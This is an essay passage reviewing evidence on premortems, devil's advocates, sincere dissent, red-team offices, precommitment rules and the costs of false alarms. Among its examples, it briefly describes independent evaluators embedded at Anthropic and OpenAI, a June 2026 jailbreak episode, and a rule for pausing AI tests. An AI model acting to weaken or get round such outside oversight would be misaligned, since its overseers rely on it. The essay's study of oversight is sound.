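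The best evidence that premortems improve ideas comes from a 2016 experiment that Collins describes. The researchers gave 101 experienced program managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo, and 45 minutes to find the risks. The participants worked in teams of four to six, some trained in premortems and some in brainstorming. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, proposed better changes to the plan, and found more of the serious problems that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise. There were only about 17 to 25 teams, so the result needs repeating.

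It is much less clear whether premortems change what people do. Army cadets who used one before short field exercises committed fewer fouls than cadets who planned in the standard way. But *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found no such benefit in three experiments and a pilot with a total of 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as further research, which makes sense because people can't change causes they don't control. An organization would do better to ask which of its own decisions led to the imagined failure.

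A related remedy, asking students to list reasons they might do badly on an exam, has not held up well either. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate an earlier finding that students became less overconfident about the exam after making such a list.

The timing of a premortem also limits it. Koller and Lovallo explain that teams hold one after deciding to go ahead, to reduce the risks rather than reopen the decision. People are more willing to talk because nobody is threatening the project, but they cannot conclude that it should stop. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, worry that news of one could leak and weaken support for a strategy, and that participants could use it to water down a plan. They have therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record.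 This protects candor but prevents anyone from checking later whether the group ignored any of the dangers it had identified.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against a proposal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, report that groups with a devil's advocate also did better than groups given only an expert's recommendation. The same was true of groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a rival plan.

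Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers rather than students, and found that groups using either technique made better strategic decisions than groups that sought consensus. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups whose members each held different facts also chose better with a devil's advocate than in free discussion. But the groups with a devil's advocate had more personal friction, which could make their decisions harder to carry out.

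The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a real one, and tested this in two experiments published in 2001. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants who all favored compensation below $150,000 in a personal injury case discussed it by computer with what they believed were three other people. The researchers had written the other members' messages. Some participants saw everyone agree, some saw one member sincerely argue for a much larger sum, and some saw a member make the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

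Afterward, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favor of their own position, so the exercise had apparently helped them convince themselves they were right.

Part of the reason may be that an assigned objection isn't evidence of what the critic believes. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a plan is badly flawed. A colleague would sincerely object 60% of the time if the plan were flawed and 10% of the time if it were sound. If the colleague objects, the manager's estimate should rise to 72%. A devil's advocate objects either way, so the estimate should stay at 30% unless the arguments themselves give the manager reason to change it.

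Nemeth's second experiment shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed solutions. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, so her objection should have carried as much information as a sincere dissenter's. Yet none of the three kinds of devil's advocate, including this one, significantly improved the number or quality of solutions, while a sincere dissenter using the same script improved both. Nemeth thinks that people engage less with a role-player because they cannot change the mind of someone who is acting, and because the role takes no courage.

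If she is right, calling a real dissenter a devil's advocate could let his colleagues politely disregard him. James Thomson, who worked in the Johnson White House, wrote in 1968 that this happened to George Ball, the under secretary of state who opposed the war in Vietnam. Once Ball had expressed his doubts, his colleagues treated him as the in-house devil's advocate. They let him speak and could feel that they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued.

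Schwenk's and Nemeth's results conflict less than they seem to. Schwenk mostly compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth was chiefly interested in how an assigned critic compared with a sincere one. They also measured different benefits. A critic who points out that the laptops are too slow supplies a useful fact whether or not he means it, but Nemeth's experiments used scripted arguments, so only sincerity could vary. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), a test with 201 employees and managers, supports a middle position. It found that real disagreement countered one-sided searches for information better than a devil's advocate did.

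Sincere dissent can help a group choose well even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates when no member had enough facts to see who was best. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement found the best one more often, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate. So one simple remedy is to ask people for their preferences before a meeting and invite those who disagree.

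De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefit of conflict breaks down quickly as the conflict becomes more intense. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, which combines data from 78 articles, concludes that disagreement over strategy among top managers harms their companies on balance. It is weaker evidence about cause, because a failing company gives its managers more to disagree about. Still, it is the closest thing to a test outside the laboratory, and it does not support the idea that boards that argue more are better at anticipating what could happen.

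Even Nemeth makes an exception for one kind of assigned criticism. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises an investment company that, just after deciding on a purchase, has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then defend the memo under questioning. She calls this close to a clone of authentic dissent. That is plausible, since several days of work might produce real doubts, but she is giving her impression rather than a measured result.

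### Critics with an office

Some governments and companies have given the job of disagreeing to a permanent body. Israel created its devil's advocate department after the surprise attack of 1973. Yosef Kuperwasser, who once headed research in Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the department's papers go directly to senior decision makers. The CIA set up its Red Cell within days of the September 11 attacks. In 2004, after the 9/11 Commission called for making the exercise of imagination routine, Congress required the intelligence agencies to put someone in charge of alternative analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describe the two newest arrangements, both at frontier labs.

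| Body | What it can do | What others control |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's devil's advocate department | Write papers against the prevailing assessment and send them to the top | Whether the assessment changes |
| The CIA's Red Cell | Write deliberately contrarian papers for senior officials | Whether anyone acts on them |
| Undercover testers at American airports | Try to carry mock weapons and bombs through checkpoints | Whether screening improves, and whether the public sees the results |
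| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Work with access like an employee's and publish reports that Anthropic cannot veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Publish independently on work within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Nobody has run a controlled trial of any of these methods, and the record of individual cases is mixed. In 2023, the Israeli department did not shift the belief that Hamas was deterred. In 2011, American officials had a red team review the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to the journalist Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012), the team's most skeptical member put the chance at about 40%, well below the estimates of the CIA's lead analysts. President Obama heard this and ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden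 was there.

The airport tests had the most visible effect. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers had gotten banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency the same day. A 96% failure rate is harder to dismiss than a contrarian memo, which a reader can always treat as one more opinion. But the searches improved much more slowly. When reporters asked in 2017 whether screeners were still failing about 80% of the time, they were told that the figure was roughly right.

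The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have been in place for only weeks, so there is no evidence yet on their effects. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have not always challenged the banks enough. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision in the years before the financial crisis. He found that examiners had deferred too much to the banks and that staff were reluctant to speak up. Bank regulators also have the legal power to order changes, while the powers the two labs announced mainly concern access and publication.

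Access alone can still help. An assessor who talked to both OpenAI's leaders and its responders in the early summer of 2026 might have told the leaders about the warnings they missed. But the on-call staff who saw those warnings thought the test could continue, and an outsider who had spent months among them might well have agreed.

### Rules agreed in advance

A hospital board could decide in January that if the river passes a marked height, the maintenance chief will move the portable generators upstairs without asking anyone. The rule specifies a sign, an action and a person. The board decides while it is calm and the consequences are still distant, so nobody has to reopen the argument about the scanner as the water rises. If the generators aren't moved when the river passes the mark, everyone can see who failed to act. American officials and Anthropic had no such rule for jailbreaks in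 June 2026.

Psychologists have good evidence that such commitments work for individuals. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) review studies in which people who had to decide when, where and how they would do something were more likely to exercise, meet deadlines and get flu shots. In the Philippines, researchers offered some bank customers an account that locked up their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Those customers saved 81% more, on average, than customers who didn't get the offer.

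Organizations usually have no such lock, because whoever writes a rule can generally waive it. NASA managers, for example, waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's damaged seals for six flights in a row.

The MERIT study, a large Australian trial that Ken Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, found that a rule changed staff behavior but was often not followed. Twelve hospitals chosen at random told staff to call an emergency team whenever a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs crossed set limits, while another 11 carried on as before. Hospitals with the rule called emergency teams nearly three times as often (8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1). Yet staff there called a team for only 30% of the patients who crossed a limit and later went into intensive care, even though they were trained, had a clear rule and a patient in front of them, and had no budget to protect.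 The rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was about the same in both groups.

A rule can also fail because it relies on a warning sign that comes too late. Since the early 1990s, American law has required regulators to take set steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that regulators had used these powers ten times as often since 2008. But every bank that went through this process because of low capital and then failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Capital tends to fall after loans have gone bad. OpenAI's new rule for pausing tests after severe alerts has no public track record yet, and it will do little if people often waive it.

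### The cost of false alarms

Every method described so far is meant to make organizations respond to more warnings, but most warnings come to nothing. *Hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that to prevent the *Challenger* accident, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same official danger category as the seals. Grounding the fleet for a week to investigate each one would have kept the shuttle on the ground for over 13 years.

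According to the journalist Ron Suskind in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said after September 11 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Under the rule that prevention is justified when the probability of a loss times its size exceeds the cost of preventing it (p × L > C), Cheney's standard replaces a p of 0.01 with 1, so it would justify spending up to 100 times as much as the danger warrants.

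The swine flu campaign of 1976 is the usual example of an overreaction. In February, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died from an influenza virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would offer a vaccine to every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, which caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyze, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. No pandemic came. Officials stopped the campaign in December, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control soon lost his job.

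Starting the campaign was easier to defend than its reputation suggests. If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, and the vaccine would prevent half the deaths, it would save 1,000 lives on average, against roughly 400 cases of an illness that most patients survive. But the odds had changed by October, when the injections began. Nobody had detected the virus for months, and it had never been found spreading outside Fort Dix. In a 1978 review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision, and for not planning when to reconsider. Officials had reason to fear that if they waited for a second outbreak, influenza would spread faster than they could vaccinate. But advance rules are as useful for stopping as for acting, and officials could have agreed in March on what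 would make them keep the vaccine in storage.

The estimates of Iraq's weapons were a different kind of error, because analysts imagined a threat in detail but gave little thought to a less alarming explanation. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and after September 11 they did not want to miss another threat, so in one sense they were overcorrecting, as Betts would have expected. But the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that they had started from a shared presumption and had not used red teams or devil's advocates to test it. Few of them seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have got rid of the weapons but still acted as if he were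 hiding something. The State Department's intelligence office dissented about the nuclear program in the text of the estimate, but the war went ahead.

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, planners had also concentrated on the worst case. Doshi argues in *How should we plan for pandemics* that after four years of such preparation, officials treated a fairly mild virus as an unfolding disaster, and that governments need a separate response for new viruses that turn out to be mild or limited. One reply, in DomPrep's *Emergency Medical Services Archives*, is that the preparations left some useful training behind. Drills did, but school closures left less. Doshi's proposal is the better answer because planners would keep imagining the worst case while also imagining a mild one and having a cheaper plan ready for it.

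### Whether decisions changed

Premortems seem to give teams better lists of risks, but nobody has shown that they make an organization drop or delay a plan. Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters have changed groups' choices, but in experiments that lasted hours and put nobody's career at stake. Rules set in advance have the best evidence of changing what people do on the job, but in the Australian hospitals that change did not affect patient outcomes.

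Disasters are too rare for most organizations to learn whether a method prevents them, but ordinary failures are common. A company that approves 200 projects a year could hold a premortem on a random half of them before the vote, keep the lists of possible causes of failure, and count how many projects it changed, postponed or rejected in each half. Two years later it could compare overruns and cancellations between the two halves. The trial would take a few hundred hours of meetings.
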